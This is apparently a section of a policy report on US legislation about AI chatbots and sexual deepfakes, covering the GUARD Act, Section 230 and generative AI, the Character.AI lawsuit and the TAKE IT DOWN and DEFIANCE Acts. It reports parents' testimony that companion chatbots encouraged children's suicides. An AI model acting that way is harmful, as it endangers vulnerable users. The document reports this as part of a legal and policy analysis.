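The Senate has handled chatbots in separate bills. Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026 with a fellow Republican, John Curtis, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. Common Dreams reported that the Commerce Committee advanced it alongside KOSA and bills on AI toys and young people's privacy when they use AI. Fight for the Future warned that the day's bills would lead to nationwide age verification and let the FTC push material on abortion and sex education offline, extending an old argument about KOSA to AI.

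Companion chatbots, which people talk to over time as they would a friend or romantic partner, have drawn the strongest proposals. In September 2025 parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots had encouraged their children's suicides. The next month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. It would also require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human. A ban is simpler to enforce than a duty of care, since nobody has to decide whether a design was reasonable. But it would cut off teenagers who use companions harmlessly, and adults would have to verify their ages too.

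Parents can already sue, and the outcome depends partly on whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. The law protects companies for information from "another information content provider", such as a user who posts on Facebook. A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own system, although the user prompted it and the system learned from other people's writing. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it, which makes it hard for an AI company to claim it had no part in the reply. Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said it doesn't protect generative AI. The company's case is stronger when a chatbot only quotes or links to a page someone else wrote.

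Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. Hawley sought unanimous consent for it that December, and this time Cruz objected. The courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI either. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, relying mainly on the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge let most of it proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could produce a broader ruling.

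### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has gone furthest on sexual deepfakes, which show real people naked or in sexual acts. In 2019 the research firm Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent. Making a deepfake used to take hundreds of images and some skill with editing software. By 2024 one or two photographs were enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Congress’s bipartisan effort against sexually explicit AI deepfakes*. The article quotes Durbin telling Politico in May 2024 that hundreds of phone apps could make sexual deepfakes. It doesn't name the Politico reporter, so it's unclear whether Kern did the interview.

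Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Kern had left Politico before the Senate vote.

The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Threatening to publish them can also be a crime. Publishing them carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and images that are a matter of public concern are exempt.

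Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the victim or someone acting for them, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this requirement. The criminal ban applied immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

Few people objected to the criminal ban. The EFF and other civil liberties groups criticised the removal rule, because 48 hours may be too little time to check whether a request is honest. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Copyright law's similar removal system penalises knowingly false claims and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither. Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use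 the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

These are serious flaws, but the rule covers a narrower category than KOSA's list of harms. A moderator can usually see whether an image is sexual, even if consent is harder to establish. Deciding whether a video might worsen an eating disorder takes much more judgement. By early December 2026 the removal duty had applied for just over six months, a short time to judge how often platforms take down lawful images.

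The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives victims no right to sue. Aikey (2026) argues in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* that removing images is not enough, and supports the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims seek damages. Mollenkamp reports in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* that the bill would cover people who make or possess a sexual deepfake and intend to share it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication and threats, so it does not cover someone who has made such an image but has not yet done either. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. Its House supporters, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, said that month that they were making progress with House leaders, but the bill was still waiting for a House vote in March.
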